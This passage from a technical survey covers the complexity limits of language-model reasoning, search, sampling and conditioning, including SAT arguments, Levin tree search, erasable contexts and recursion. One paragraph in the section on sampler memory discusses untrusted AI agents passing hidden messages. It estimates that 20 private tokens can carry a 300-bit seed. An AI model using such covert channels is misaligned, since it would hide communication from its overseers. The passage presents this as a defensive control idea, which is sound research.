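A single chain of thought of polynomial length stays within polynomial time. A search procedure runs many chains with ordinary code between them, so its power depends on how many chains it can run and how much computation that code does.

### Adding up the cost

Suppose the controller calls the model at most $B(n)$ times on an input of length $n$. In each call the model writes at most $t(n)$ tokens, and the text in front of it never exceeds $\ell(n)$ tokens. A token written after a text of length $\ell$ costs some polynomial $c(\ell)$, roughly $\ell^2$ operations if the program recomputes everything. The verifier spends at most $v(n)$ steps on each candidate, and the controller spends $k(n)$ steps on its own bookkeeping. The total is then

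$$T(n) \;\leq\; B(n)\,\big[\,t(n)\,c(\ell(n)) + v(n)\,\big] + k(n).$$

Sums and products of polynomials are polynomials, so if every quantity on the right is polynomial in $n$, the running time of the whole system is too. With greedy decoding, any problem that the system decides is then in P. With sampling, the problem is in BPP, provided the system answers every input correctly with probability at least some fixed number above 1/2. The argument doesn't depend on how the controller arranges the calls, so it covers best-of-$N$, voting, reflection, tree search, groups of agents that exchange messages, and any mixture of these.

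The polynomial bound permits computations that nobody could run on a long input. For example, a system that writes $n^2$ separate chains of $n^3$ tokens each, without storing intermediate results, needs about $n^2 \cdot n^3 \cdot (n^3)^2 = n^{11}$ operations.

It matters that every limit is a function of the original input, because a procedure made entirely of polynomial-time steps can take more than polynomial time overall if its text grows quickly enough. If a controller asks $n$ times for a revision twice as long as the previous draft, each call takes polynomial time in the length of the text it starts from, but the last draft is $2^n$ times as long as the first.

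Experimenters usually fix the budget as a number. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) allows 131,072 tokens for a mathematics or programming question and 393,216 for an episode of agent work, and multiplies these allowances for procedures that make more calls. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) assigns each primitive operation an amount of resource use and requires the total to stay below a declared budget. A fixed number is a polynomial of degree zero, so such a system stays within polynomial time, but the experiment does not show how large a budget longer inputs would need. The number of tokens a model writes does not show this either. In *LLM Complexity*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found rank correlations of only 0.008 to 0.213 between output length and worst-case time complexity across twelve tasks and five models.

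### Solving SAT on a polynomial budget

Suppose some system with a polynomial budget finds a satisfying assignment for every satisfiable formula with probability at least $1/p(n)$, where $p$ is a polynomial. The probability may be small, but a clause checker confirms each success exactly, so we can simply try again. After $3p(n)$ independent runs, the probability of having missed every time is at most

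$$\left(1-\frac{1}{p(n)}\right)^{3p(n)} \leq\; e^{-3} \approx 0.05.$$

If no run succeeds, the system answers "unsatisfiable". It is never wrong about an unsatisfiable formula, because no assignment could pass the checker, and it is wrong about a satisfiable one at most 5 per cent of the time. This is a BPP algorithm for SAT, and since every problem in NP reduces to SAT, all of NP would lie inside BPP.

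Most theorists think it very unlikely that any system with a polynomial budget can solve every satisfiable formula of size $n$ with probability at least $1/p(n)$, for some fixed polynomial $p$. Such a system would give SAT circuits of polynomial size, which would collapse the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes above NP. If they are right, every system with a polynomial budget has satisfiable formulas on which its chance of success is below $1/n$, others on which it is below $1/n^2$, and so on for every polynomial. Better prompts, a cleverer controller or a different network might change which formulas these are, but there would always be some.

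Using a language model to guess answers and a verifier to check them doesn't guarantee that NP problems can be solved in polynomial time, even though the setup resembles the imaginary nondeterministic machine that gives NP its name. That machine answers "yes" if any of its possible guesses would pass the check, and its running time is the length of a single run, even when there are $2^n$ possible guesses. A sampler's running time includes every guess it makes, including the failures. If one assignment in $2^n$ works and the guesses are uniform, the sampler needs $2^n$ guesses on average.

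A trained model should do better than uniform guessing, and how much better determines whether sampling is practical. Take a formula with $n$ variables and exactly one satisfying assignment, and suppose the model sets each variable correctly with probability $q$, independently of the others. One sample succeeds with probability $q^n$, so a 95 per cent chance of at least one success requires $\ln 0.05/\ln(1-q^n)$ samples.

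| Accuracy per variable | Variables | Success per sample | Samples for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | $9\times10^{-16}$ | $3\times10^{15}$ |
| 0.9 | 50 | 0.005 | 580 |
| 0.9 | 500 | $1.3\times10^{-23}$ | $2\times10^{23}$ |
| 0.99 | 500 | 0.0066 | 455 |
| $1-1/n$ | 50 | 0.364 | 7 |
| $1-1/n$ | 500 | 0.368 | 7 |

At 90 per cent accuracy per variable, repeated sampling makes a nearly useless model a good solver for formulas with 50 variables, but has no noticeable effect at 500. Each sample's success rate holds steady only if the model becomes more accurate per variable as formulas grow. If its error rate is $1/n$, the success rate settles near $1/e$, or about 0.37. An error rate of $\varepsilon$ gives a success rate of about $e^{-\varepsilon n}$, so polynomially many samples are enough only if $\varepsilon n$ grows no faster than $\log n$.

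The calculation does not require the values to be chosen independently. A language model chooses each value based on the earlier ones, and the calculation is the same if $q$ is the probability of the right value given that all earlier values are right. Several satisfying assignments would raise the chance of finding one, since their probabilities add up.

### Best-of-$N$ against majority vote

With a clause checker, one correct sample is enough. Without a checker, the controller may have to take a vote, and this can need far more samples. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms*, compare the two methods through the gap between the correct answer $o^*$ and its closest rival:

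$$\Delta = p(o^*) - \max_{o \neq o^*} p(o).$$

Here $p(o)$ is the probability that the model ends with answer $o$, added up over all the chains of thought that lead there. To fail with probability at most $\delta$, it is enough to draw

$$N \geq \frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{\Delta} \;\text{ for best-of-}N, \qquad N \geq \frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{\Delta^2} \;\text{ for majority vote.}$$

Both rates are the best possible in general, up to the logarithm.

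The square comes from noise in the vote count. After $N$ samples, the correct answer leads its rival by about $N\Delta$ votes on average, but chance moves the lead by about $\sqrt{N}$ votes in either direction. The average lead exceeds the noise only when $N$ is larger than about $1/\Delta^2$. Best-of-$N$ needs the correct answer to appear just once, and each sample is correct with probability at least $\Delta$.

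Suppose the model gives the correct answer 31 per cent of the time and a particular wrong answer 29 per cent of the time, and its other answers are scattered. With this gap of 0.02, majority vote needs about 4,000 samples for a 95 per cent chance of success. Best-of-$N$ with a perfect scorer needs nine, far fewer than the bound of about 300, because its success depends only on how often the correct answer appears, regardless of the gap.

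The theorem assumes that the correct answer is already the model's most likely one. If a wrong answer is more likely, extra votes make the error more certain, whereas a perfect scorer can still pick out a correct answer that appears once in a thousand samples. The comparison also assumes a reward that is highest only at the correct answer. Huang and colleagues argue that this assumption loses no generality, since $p$ itself is such a reward whenever $\Delta$ is positive. But the controller does not have access to $p$. If it estimates $p$ by counting samples, it is voting again and needs on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ samples. The reduction in samples therefore depends on an independent verifier, and a verifier that makes mistakes can eliminate it.

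Neither method helps much if the correct answer is exponentially unlikely. With $\Delta = 2^{-n}$, best-of-$N$ may need about $2^n$ samples and majority vote about $4^n$. Majority vote needs few samples to turn a fixed advantage, which the definition of BPP requires, into near certainty, but it needs far too many when the advantage shrinks this fast as inputs grow.

### Reflection

If a model reflects by writing $r$ drafts of $d$ tokens, each followed by a critique of $e$ tokens, the transcript has $r(d+e)$ tokens plus the controller's fixed instructions. We can treat it as one chain of thought of that length, in which the controller occasionally supplies a few tokens. Reflection without outside help therefore adds exactly as much computational power as a longer chain, though the model may use that length well or badly.

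In best-of-$N$, all the samples come from the same distribution, but outside feedback can change the odds from one attempt to the next. Huang and colleagues prove that a transformer can do better if it receives a score after each answer. They combine several expert networks side by side in a wider one. In each round, the combined network selects an expert, writes that expert's answer and receives a score, which a learning rule built into the weights uses to guide the next selection. Over many rounds, the gap between its score and the best expert's shrinks towards zero. The result shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them, and at least one expert must be able to solve the problem.

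For SAT, we can calculate how much good feedback helps. Suppose the checker reports a violated clause, and the draft differs from the only satisfying assignment in $d$ variables. At least one of the clause's three variables must be wrong, because the satisfying assignment makes that clause true. If the model flips one of the three at random, it repairs an error with probability at least 1/3, so $d$ repairs in a row succeed with probability at least $3^{-d}$. A draft with 90 per cent of 50 variables right has five errors, so the chance is at least 1 in 243. With 500 variables at the same accuracy, there are 50 errors, and the guarantee falls to about 1 in $7\times10^{23}$, no better than the guarantee for drawing a fresh sample each time. A model that was good at choosing which variable to flip would do much better, but the checker can't help with that choice because a violated clause doesn't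 identify the variable at fault.

### Tree search guided by the model

Repeated attempts can also go wrong in the same way each time. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini solved only 17.7 per cent of one group of program-verification tasks in 50 attempts, and just three of those solutions came after the tenth attempt. The paper gives this kind of anchoring on an early strategy as a reason to use tree search.

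A language model's probabilities can guide that choice. Each node of the tree is a partial solution, and its probability $\pi$ is the product of the probabilities of the steps leading to it. A search that always extends the most probable node first may never find a solution, even if one exists. *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees* (Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which one branch is an infinite chain of nodes, each with $\pi = 1/2$. The solution is on the other branch and has $\pi$ at most 1/4, so the search follows the chain and never reaches it.

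Their remedy, Levin tree search, divides depth by probability and always extends the node for which the result is smallest. As the chain gets longer its cost rises, and the search eventually turns to the other side. If $d(s)$ is the depth of a solution $s$, counting the root as depth 1, the number of nodes that the search expands is at most

$$\min_{s}\; \frac{d(s)}{\pi(s)},$$

where the minimum is over all solutions.

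To prove the bound, let $c$ be the smallest ratio of depth to probability among the solutions. Every node expanded before that solution has a ratio of at most $c$, so its depth is at most $c$ times its probability. Each expanded node lies on a path from the root to a leaf of the explored tree. The number of expanded nodes on each path is at most the leaf's depth, and therefore at most $c$ times the leaf's probability. The leaves' probabilities sum to at most 1, so the total number of expanded nodes is at most $c$.

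For the 50-variable formula with $q=0.9$, the solution has depth 51 and probability 0.005, so the bound is about 9,900 expansions. Repeated sampling has a similar guarantee. If all samples have the same maximum depth $d_{\max}$, the expected number of steps is at most $d_{\max}/\pi^+$, where $\pi^+$ is the combined probability of all solutions within that depth. With a single solution, the two formulas agree. With many solutions, the sampling bound can be lower because it uses their combined probability, while the Levin bound uses the probability of only one. The three-variable formula used earlier has five satisfying assignments, each with probability 1/8 under uniform guessing. The sampling bound is $4/(5/8)=6.4$ steps, and the Levin bound is $4/(1/8)=32$, which is more than the 15 nodes in the whole tree.

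Sampling never finds a solution if every solution lies deeper than $d_{\max}$. Orseau and colleagues therefore vary the depth of the samples in the pattern 1, 2, 1, 4, 1, 2, 1, 8, and so on, which increases the search effort by a factor logarithmic in $d/\pi^+$. On 1,000 levels of the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, both of their algorithms were competitive with a leading planning program when a trained network supplied the probabilities.

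When the model's probabilities carry no information, tree search takes exponential time in whatever order it visits the nodes. If a binary tree has one solution at depth $d$ and every branch is equally likely, the search must look through most of the $2^d$ candidates. *Levin Tree Search with Context Models* (2023) shows that the Levin bound is nearly tight in such cases by giving a lower bound on the number of nodes whose cost is no higher than the solution's. Levin search is guaranteed to take polynomial time only if the model assigns some solution a probability of at least one over a polynomial, and plain sampling needs much the same condition.

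*Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (Pendurkar and Sharon, 2026) applies Levin search to language models. Each step of the tree is a "thought", a short passage such as one move in a plan, and the program samples at most three thoughts from each node. This limit saves work but weakens the guarantee, because the bound now covers only the part of the tree that the model sampled. The bound is also only on the time to reach a finished answer, which may be wrong.

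They compared it with guided depth-first search, which follows the best-looking branch to its end before trying another. In Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks, the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 produced correct plans at these rates.

| Steps needed | Levin search | Depth-first search |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3 | 20.0 |
| 4 | 28.6 | 19.0 |
| 6 | 17.8 | 9.2 |
| 8 | 10.6 | 4.6 |
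| 10 | 8.0 | 7.1 |
| 12 | 6.5 | 0.0 |

On short logical proofs, the same model reached 70.4 per cent with Levin search and 49.0 per cent with depth-first search. On sorting five numbers, the two methods tied at 47 per cent. Levin search was equal or better in every setting, partly because it uses the model's probabilities directly as guidance, while depth-first search often needed extra calls to evaluate thoughts. Pendurkar and Sharon chose budgets that let depth-first search finish an answer on every problem, so its lower scores were not simply the result of running out of budget.

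The decline with length fits the theory, since the probability of a longer solution is a product of more probabilities. At 12 steps, a smaller Llama model and the seven-billion-parameter Qwen 2 solved no problems with either method. All these models are small and well behind current ones, so the experiment is better evidence about the search methods than about what language models can now do.

### A perfect evaluator would have to solve SAT

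Tree search can improve on the model's probabilities if something can recognise dead ends early. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines the ideal tool for this, a process verifier that accepts a partial text exactly when some continuation would make it valid.

The process verifier can greatly reduce the number of model calls. Suppose the only valid text is a string of $D$ zeros, and each call produces one token, 0 or 1 with equal probability. If we check only complete strings, we need $2^D$ attempts on average, or $2^D \cdot D$ calls. If the process verifier checks after every token, we discard each wrong token at once and need two tries per position on average, or $2D$ calls. For $D=50$, that is 100 calls instead of about $6\times10^{16}$.

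With such a verifier, we could solve a SAT formula with $n$ variables in at most about $n$ queries, without ever undoing a choice. Take the three-variable formula again, whose first clause is $p_1 \vee p_2 \vee p_3$, and propose "false" for each variable in turn. The verifier accepts $p_1$ false, because two satisfying assignments begin that way, and then accepts $p_2$ false. It rejects $p_3$ false, because the first clause would fail, so we set $p_3$ to true, which completes a satisfying assignment.

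But a perfect verifier of partial solutions can itself solve SAT, because it accepts the empty assignment exactly when the formula has some satisfying assignment. If the verifier runs in polynomial time, then P = NP. If it doesn't, no polynomial bounds the term $v(n)$ in the budget, and the long running time has only moved from sampling to verification.

Botta and colleagues prove the matching hardness result with a different NP-complete problem, picking numbers from a list that add up to a given total. Checking a selection only requires adding up its numbers, but generating a valid one is NP-hard even when the model makes each choice by coin flip. They also describe a difficulty that does not depend on P versus NP. A model may behave differently after one particular long prefix, and a program that can only query the model may have to try exponentially many prefixes to find it.

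Practical evaluators are therefore either incomplete or fallible. A program can quickly reject any partial assignment that already violates a clause. This check never discards a solution, but it lets through many dead ends whose contradictions appear only later. A trained evaluator may recognise some of those but will sometimes reject a good branch, so the search should be able to go back. Botta and colleagues use a trained verifier to trigger the deletion of the last few tokens, which the model then rewrites by choosing the most probable token at each step. When CodeLlama wrote test cases for Python functions, this method improved accuracy and diversity and used less computation than ordinary sampling methods.

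### Time and memory

Backtracking makes it necessary to distinguish space from time, which the budget formula does not do. An ordinary chain of thought only adds text, so every step takes up at least one token in the context, even on failed branches that the model will never need again. A context of polynomial length therefore allows only polynomially many steps. A system that erases text can reuse the same space. With $S$ positions and $V$ possible tokens, there are $V^S$ different full contexts, and a deterministic system can pass through exponentially many of them before it repeats one.

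Three papers led by Chenxiao Yang study what erasing generated text makes possible. In *PENCIL* (Yang, Srebro and colleagues, 2025), the model marks the start of a subtask, works on it and marks the answer. A simple rule then deletes the working and keeps the answer. If a Turing machine takes $T$ steps and uses $S$ squares of tape, PENCIL can simulate it with $O(T)$ generated tokens and a context of only $O(S)$.

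Erasing text shortens the context considerably, even on small problems. For SAT with ten variables, the longest text in the context fell from 13,804 tokens to 2,507. For deciding whether formulas with "for some" and "for every" are true, which is PSPACE-complete, it fell from 151,661 to 649. A small transformer trained on the records of a backtracking solver answered all the ten-variable SAT questions correctly with erasing and half of them without, which is chance level. Erasing doesn't change the number of tokens the model generates, but each one takes less computation because attention has less text to cover. *Reasoning with Context Management and External Memory* (2026) combines this deletion rule with a store outside the context.

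Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) make a stronger-sounding claim in *On Powerful Ways to Generate*. They extend masked diffusion models, which start with a row of blanks and fill them in any order, several at a time. In their version, called any-process generation, the model can also turn a written token back into a blank, insert new blanks and delete old ones. They prove that with a context of polynomial length, this model can solve every problem in PSPACE, whereas ordinary chains of thought and ordinary masked diffusion are limited to P. They call this "an exponential improvement from P".

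This is right about memory, since a search that would fill an exponentially long context can fit in a polynomial one. But the theorem doesn't limit the number of decoding steps. The model needs $O(T)$ decoding steps to reproduce a computation that takes $T$ parallel steps, so a search that takes exponential time still takes exponential time. Filling in many blanks at once doesn't avoid this, because a polynomial context has room for only polynomially many operations per step. Each step therefore takes polynomial time, and if we also limit the number of steps to a polynomial, the whole system is in P. Nobody has proved that PSPACE is larger than P, so even the gain in memory rests on an assumption if we state it in terms of complexity classes.

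Reusing memory doesn't require a new kind of model either. A controller can have an ordinary language model examine the $2^n$ assignments one at a time and discard each transcript. The limit to P applies to a single transcript that can't be erased.

Any-process generation solved 99.28 per cent of Sudoku puzzles with 1.2 million parameters. The best left-to-right model solved 87.18 per cent with 42 million, and the best ordinary masked diffusion model solved 89.49 per cent with 6 million. Yang and colleagues stress that they trained their model on 100 puzzles, compared with 1.8 million for the others. The gap in training data is smaller than that, because each of the 100 puzzles supplied about 25,000 recorded steps of a backtracking solver, including its dead ends and retreats, for a total of about 2.5 million training examples. The result is good evidence that a small network can learn to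 search when it is trained on a solver's steps and has a way to erase. It can't support a claim about complexity classes, since every puzzle was a nine-by-nine grid.

Recursion can extend a model's capability further. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) let the model call itself on a subtask with a fresh context. The surrounding program stores the suspended context and adds only the subtask's answer to it when the call finishes. If calls may nest to any depth, the system can solve every problem in EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in $2^{p(n)}$ steps for input length $n$ and some polynomial $p$, while each context stays polynomial in length. However, the number of suspended contexts may grow exponentially, so the system may still need exponential memory outside the model's active context.

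The following table shows which problems each arrangement can solve when every individual context has polynomial length.

| Use of the context | No limit on steps | Polynomially many steps |
|---|---|---|
| Append only | P | P |
| Erase or summarise | PSPACE | P |
| Call itself to any depth | EXPTIME | P |

The middle column contains real differences. EXPTIME is provably larger than P, so deep recursion with small contexts can solve strictly more problems than one append-only context of polynomial length. The last column is the relevant one for someone who has to wait for the answer.

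These theorems also assume that the network makes no mistakes. A model that errs once in a million steps completes ten million steps without an error in only about one of every 22,000 runs. Exponentially long searches would need either exponentially small error rates or some way to catch and repair errors.

Experiments with recursion show gains at feasible sizes. Yang and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model to follow a backtracking search for SAT, with one recursive call for each new variable assignment. It correctly answered 98 per cent of easy questions, 95 per cent of medium ones, and 64 per cent of hard ones, which it had not seen in training. General-purpose models that received only a prompt scored between 46 and 53 per cent on the hard set, where guessing gives 50. This comparison mixes the effects of recursion and special training. A second experiment separates them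 better, because it trained the same small network in three formats on positions from four-by-four Go. On positions that required longer searches than those in training, the recursive version reproduced the solver's whole search 38.5 per cent of the time, against 5.6 per cent for PENCIL and 1.0 per cent for an ordinary chain of thought.

### Counting calls to outside solvers

Many language model systems can run programs, and a model that passes a formula to a SAT solver may solve instances it could never work through in text. Whether the combined system runs in polynomial time depends on how we count the solver's work.

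Complexity theorists often treat such a helper as an oracle, a black box that answers in one step. A polynomial-time machine with an oracle for SAT can decide everything in NP and coNP. This describes the machine's power given the oracle and leaves out the time needed to compute the oracle's answers. The general theorems in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* likewise limit what a system of models and tools can do relative to its tools. They become statements about ordinary time and memory only if the tools themselves keep within stated limits. The running time of a real system includes the solver's running time, so if the solver takes exponential time on some formulas, the system does too.

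A count of tokens can miss most of the computation, because a model can write a twenty-line program that runs for $2^n$ steps. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* accounts for this by limiting tool calls and elapsed time as well as tokens.

The oracle model is more doubtful when the "oracle" is the language model itself. Rafiuddin and Khan (2025), in *A Formal Analysis of Chain-of-Thought Prompting via Turing Reductions*, treat each subprompt as a query that receives a correct answer in one step. They acknowledge that this is an idealisation, since real models take time and make mistakes, but it leaves out the computation time that is in question. If the model answers each subprompt in polynomial time, then answering polynomially many subprompts also takes polynomial time, and the model has no SAT oracle unless someone supplies one.

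Rafiuddin and Khan also state that, if P ≠ NP, the number of queries a polynomial-time machine needs to decide SAT grows at least in proportion to $n$. This is false with a SAT oracle, because the single query "is this formula satisfiable?" is enough. They report that accuracy on SAT rose from 56 to 89 per cent as the number of subprompts went from 1 to 100, but they say they varied the last decimal place of the tabulated values, so the figures are poor evidence.

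A weaker bound does hold for finding an assignment. Suppose a polynomial-time machine could always find a satisfying assignment with $a \log_2 n$ yes/no queries, for some constant $a$. There are only $n^a$ possible sequences of answers, so we could run the machine on each sequence without the oracle, check every assignment it produces, and solve SAT in polynomial time. If P ≠ NP, finding a satisfying assignment must therefore sometimes take more than logarithmically many queries. Asking for each variable's value in turn takes about $n$ queries.

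## Why a fast next token does not make every text easy to produce

A language model can generate each token in polynomial time, but sampling token by token produces a random text from the model's distribution. Often we want something more specific, such as the most probable text, a text that ends in a certain word, or texts drawn from a different distribution. These can be hard to produce even though every step is fast, because the model has to fix the beginning of a text before it has computed the rest.

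### Products and their factors

Suppose we want random lines such as "8051 = 83 × 97", each with a number and its two prime factors. An ordinary program can quickly choose two random primes, multiply them and print the line, even when the primes have hundreds of digits. A model that writes from left to right and keeps no notes has to print the product first. Once it has written "8051 =", it can continue correctly only by factoring 8051.

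If factoring is hard, no fast left-to-right model can produce lines like "8051 = 83 × 97", but with large random primes, with nearly the right probabilities. Anyone could give such a model the product of two of these primes as the start of a line and read off the factors, and most cryptographers believe that no ordinary computer can factor such numbers quickly. Gabriel Wu's *Theoretical Limitations of Autoregressive Models* (2023) makes this argument, and *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) applies it to prompts such as "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models* (2024) points out that the difficulty lies in the first factor, since having one factor makes the other easier to find. Every part of the reversed line, "83 × 97 = 8051", is easy to produce.

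A model that reasons privately before it answers can choose two primes first, even if its answer must give their product before the primes. It writes the primes and their product in its chain of thought, then copies out the product followed by the primes. This works only when the model chooses the number. If a user supplies it, private reasoning helps only to the extent that it lets the model run a factoring algorithm. The model must also still have its reasoning when it gives the primes. A chat system that gave the product in one reply and deleted its reasoning before the next would have to factor the number if the user then asked which primes it had multiplied.

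### Next-token probabilities that are NP-hard to approximate

*Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021) uses satisfiability instead of factoring. Its texts consist of a formula followed by an assignment that satisfies it. Each valid text $x$ has weight $(1/3)^{|x|+1}$, where $|x|$ is its length in bits, and every other text has weight zero. A program can compute the weight of a complete text quickly, since it only has to check the assignment. After a given formula, all satisfying assignments are equally likely because they have the same length.

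The next token can be hard to compute because finding its probability can solve SAT. Given any formula $\varphi$ and a new variable $z$, we can build a second formula that is true if either $z$ is true and $\varphi$ holds, or $z$ and all the other variables are false. Setting every variable to false always satisfies the second formula, but $z$ can be true in a satisfying assignment only if $\varphi$ is satisfiable. The first value after the second formula is the value of $z$, so the probability that it is "true" is above zero exactly when $\varphi$ is satisfiable.

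Lin and colleagues assume that polynomial-size circuits cannot solve every problem in NP. From this they prove that for some distributions with easily computed weights, no polynomial-time model with polynomially many parameters can approximate all the next-token probabilities to within any constant factor. This holds even if the model makes random choices, and even if every text has positive probability. It also holds however the parameters are found, so more training data or computation would not help. But this is a worst-case result, so a model could still be accurate after most of the formulas people give it.

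The theorem matters for beam search, which repeatedly extends a fixed number of partial texts by one token and keeps the most probable results. Programs often rank the finished candidates by the model's own probabilities. Lin and colleagues prove that, for some distributions, any polynomial-time model that gives every possible text a positive probability also gives some impossible text at least as much probability as a possible one, so ranking by these probabilities must produce errors. For formulas and assignments, a separate clause checker avoids these errors because it examines the finished text.

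They also prove that the limit does not apply if the model writes private tokens before the visible ones. For example, a model can privately write an assignment and then print a formula that the assignment satisfies. With suitable parameters, the set of texts that such a model can print may be any set in NP. Private tokens after the visible text add no such power. However, a program that ranks candidates by probability needs the probability of each visible text, and we can no longer compute this efficiently, since we would have to add up the probabilities of all the private texts that could have led to it.

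One partial remedy is to look ahead before choosing each token. Du, Mei and Eisner (2023), in *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention*, built a network that samples several continuations before each token and reads them. They trained it to reproduce distributions that favour assignments with few violated clauses, and tested it on 50 random 3-SAT formulas. An ordinary three-layer network predicted 87.5 per cent of the values correctly. Adding one lookahead layer raised this to 88.9 per cent, but adding two ordinary layers instead raised it to 88.6 per cent. On some other tasks, the benefit seemed to come from the extra computation rather than from the sampled continuations.

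Next-token training can still capture long-range structure. Cao and Vempala study recurrent neural networks, which read a text one token at a time and carry a memory forward. They prove that minimising next-token loss yields a model whose next $k$ tokens are practically indistinguishable from real text for any tester of limited size and running time. The size of the network grows only polynomially with $k$, but the bound on its running time grows faster than $2^k$. The theorem is consistent with the hardness results because, if $k$ is large enough to include the factors of a large number, the bound permits the network to take exponential time to find them.

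### How much private memory a sampler needs

In *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling*, Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues (2026) study which distributions a model can produce one token at a time. Their sequential sampler is a series of polynomial-size circuits, one for each position. Each circuit reads the text so far, makes fresh random choices and outputs the next token. It need not be able to compute that token's probability, so this definition is more permissive than the one Lin and colleagues studied. The circuits can have any depth, so the definition doesn't assume the constant depth of a transformer.

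The answer depends on entropy, which measures unpredictability in bits. A fair coin flip has one bit of entropy, and a token that the earlier text determines has none. Next-block pseudoentropy adds up, over all positions, how unpredictable each token looks to an observer who has read the earlier text but can do only a polynomial amount of computation. A token looks to have $h$ bits of entropy if no polynomial-size circuit given the earlier text can distinguish it from a substitute that really has $h$ bits.

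An efficient sequential sampler without private memory can closely approximate a distribution if and only if the gap between the distribution's pseudoentropy and its true entropy is small. Arnon and colleagues state this theorem precisely and credit it to earlier work by Vadhan and Zheng and by Agrawal and others. In the factoring example, the gap arises because the product completely determines the factors, but they still look partly random to an efficient observer.

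The gap between true entropy and pseudoentropy can be very large. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient test can distinguish from coin flips. If the seed has 100 bits and the output has 1,000, the true entropy is at most 100 bits but the pseudoentropy is 1,000. A program with the seed in memory can print the string easily, but a model given only the bits printed so far has no efficient way to work out the next ones, so it can't imitate the program.

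A sampler may also pass $k$ private bits from each step to the next. Arnon and colleagues show that this memory can be removed, with a small error, by making the circuits about $2^k$ times larger, apart from polynomial factors. The new circuits simulate many runs of the original sampler. At each position, they keep the private states from the runs whose token matches the actual text, then continue from one of these states chosen at random. The factor $2^k$ is 1,024 for 10 bits of memory and about $3\times10^{38}$ for 128 bits. Any method that estimates the states from independent samples needs a number of samples proportional to $2^k$, but another kind of method might be more efficient.

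Polynomial-size samplers therefore gain nothing from memory that grows only logarithmically with the length of the text. If the underlying cryptography is secure, samplers with so little memory can't faithfully produce pseudorandom strings or fresh public-key encryptions. Arnon and colleagues suggest that limiting the memory of untrusted AI agents could stop them from exchanging hidden messages, provided the agents share no secret beforehand. The limit would have to be very strict, because one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry almost 17 bits, so a model that can reread 20 private tokens has room for a 300-bit seed.

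A sampler can also do without private memory if it can insert tokens anywhere in the text. It can write the factors first and then insert the product in front of them. The same method works for any one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to invert. For some pseudorandom generators, an inserting sampler can produce the outputs but no fixed-order sampler can. Under a stronger cryptographic assumption, some distributions are still easy for an ordinary program to sample but not for an inserting sampler.

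### Finding the most probable text

Pachet and Roy (2026) prove in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* that finding a model's most probable complete text is NP-hard. For any formula with $m$ variables, they construct a model that first writes $m$ random bits, which stand for an assignment. If the assignment satisfies the formula, the model stops at once. Otherwise it writes one of two extra symbols, each with probability 1/2, and then stops.

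Each text with a satisfying assignment has probability $2^{-m}$, and each of the others has half that. For the three-variable formula used earlier, five texts have probability 1/8 and six have probability 1/16. If we could find the most probable text, we could decide SAT by checking whether its assignment satisfies the formula.

The formula is built into the model, so the theorem concerns methods that have to work for every model. The same argument also applies to a single fixed model that reads the formula from its prompt, because checking an assignment takes polynomial time.

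If P ≠ NP, beam search that keeps a polynomial number of partial texts must therefore sometimes miss the most probable text. In Pachet and Roy's construction, all partial assignments of the same length are equally probable, so their probabilities give beam search no basis for choosing which to keep. With 50 variables and 1,000 partial texts kept at each step, it ends with 1,000 arbitrary assignments out of about $10^{15}$. Ordinary sampling is unaffected because it doesn't look for the most probable text.

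### Exact conditioning requires counting

Many requests set a condition on the whole text, such as a line of exactly twelve syllables, a fixed last word, or a passage that fits between two given sentences. Sampling from the model under such a condition means keeping each acceptable text's original probability relative to the others. This is harder than finding one acceptable text, because it requires knowing, for each possible next token, the total probability of the acceptable continuations that start with it.

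The relevant complexity class, #P (pronounced "sharp P"), contains the counting versions of NP problems, which ask how many certificates exist rather than whether one exists. A problem is #P-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in #P. Counting a formula's satisfying assignments is #P-hard. It is also at least as hard as deciding SAT, since the count shows whether the formula has any.

Pachet and Roy use the same model to show that exact conditioning is #P-hard even when the only condition is the text's length. Their model stops immediately after its $m$ bits only if the assignment satisfies the formula. The probability of a text of that length is therefore the number of satisfying assignments divided by $2^m$. For the small formula this probability is 5/8, and multiplying it by 8 gives the five satisfying assignments.

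Conditions on the end of a text make it hard to produce, even when each next token is fast to compute, because so many beginnings can lead to that ending. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) gives the example of finding the probability that a text ends in the word "love". With 100,000 possible tokens, there are $10^{45}$ ways to fill the first nine positions of a ten-token text. Beam search can add up the probabilities of only the texts it finds, so its estimate can never exceed the true probability and is usually too low, as *Predictive Querying for Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2022) points out.

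Some conditions on a text are easy to meet. If we fix the beginning, for example, the model continues from there. If the next token depended only on the previous one, a program could also handle conditions on later parts of the text by working backwards from the end and computing, for each token and each remaining length, the chance of meeting the condition. But a language model's next token can depend on all the earlier ones, and in general no short summary can replace them. We can still estimate the probability of a common event by running the model repeatedly. About 10,000 samples give the probability to within one percentage point, 19 times out of 20. This doesn't work for rare events, because an event with probability $10^{-15}$ would almost certainly not occur in the sample.

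Constrained decoding tries to satisfy a condition during writing. At each step, the program forbids the tokens that would break the condition and rescales the probabilities of the rest. This can change the relative probabilities of acceptable texts even if it never reaches a dead end. Suppose a model chooses the three values of the small formula by coin flips, and the program forbids a value only when it would violate a clause. These are the resulting percentages:

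| $p_1, p_2, p_3$ | Exact conditioning | Constrained decoding |
|---|---|---|
| false, false, true | 20 | 25 |
| false, true, true | 20 | 25 |
| true, false, false | 20 | 25 |
| true, true, false | 20 | 12.5 |
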